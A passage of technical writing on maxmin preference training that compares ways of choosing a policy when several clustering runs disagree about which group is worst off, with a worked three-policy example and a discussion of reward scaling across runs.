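| Everybody | 1,000 | 50% | 5% |

Removing people who landed in the minority cluster by chance takes the fewest questions when only that cluster is questioned, and this reduces contamination even more than questioning everybody. But it can't recover minority members who were absorbed into the majority cluster. Absorption is a worse error than contamination for a maxmin objective, so the third row may be the better use of a limited budget.

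### Carrying several runs into the maxmin step

When the runs still disagree, the developer has to train one policy but doesn't have to treat one run as correct. Let $m_r(\pi)$ be the lowest cluster reward that policy $\pi$ achieves according to run $r$. Ordinary maxmin training picks one run and maximises its $m_r$. It could instead maximise the average of $m_r$ over all runs, or the lowest $m_r$ in any run. None of these rules requires matching clusters between runs, because they use only the minimum from each run.

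Suppose group A has the lowest reward in six of ten runs and group B in the other four, and there are three possible policies:

| Policy | Minimum in the six A-runs | Minimum in the four B-runs | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Z | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

A developer with a single run trains X if it is an A-run and Y if it is a B-run. A developer who averages over the runs chooses X. One who judges each policy by its worst run chooses Z, which is not the best policy in any single run but keeps both groups at or above 0.42.

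Averaging treats the share of runs as the probability that a group really is worst off. As with a lottery by seed, that share partly reflects how many starting points lead to each solution. Averaging would pick Y if fewer than 40% of runs were A-runs, Z between 40% and 55%, and X above 55%. The share is also uncertain, because six A-runs out of ten are compatible with a long-run share anywhere from 31% to 83%, so the evidence for choosing X is weak.

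Judging by the worst run avoids this problem, but a single artifact can then change which policy is chosen. Suppose an eleventh run contains a meaningless cluster and returns minimums of 0.50 for X, 0.35 for Y and 0.10 for Z. The worst-run rule switches from Z to Y, while averaging still picks X. Adding runs makes such an artifact more likely to appear. If 2% of runs produce one, a set of 100 runs has an 87% chance of containing at least one. An intermediate rule averages each policy's few lowest results. With the lowest four of the eleven, Z scores 0.34, Y 0.30 and X 0.20, so the rule picks Z despite the artifact. How many results to include depends on how much one trusts the screening of the runs.

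All three rules need rewards that are comparable across runs. Adding 0.3 to every reward in the four B-runs would make the worst-run rule pick X instead of Z. The same offset wouldn't change the averaging rule's choice, since it raises every policy equally, but tripling the rewards in the B-runs would make averaging pick Y. The developer should therefore score the same responses in every run and use one convention for the zero and the scale, such as standardised gains over the reference model, before counting how many runs favor each group. This may remove some of the six-to-four disagreement, since offsets can also change which group is lowest.
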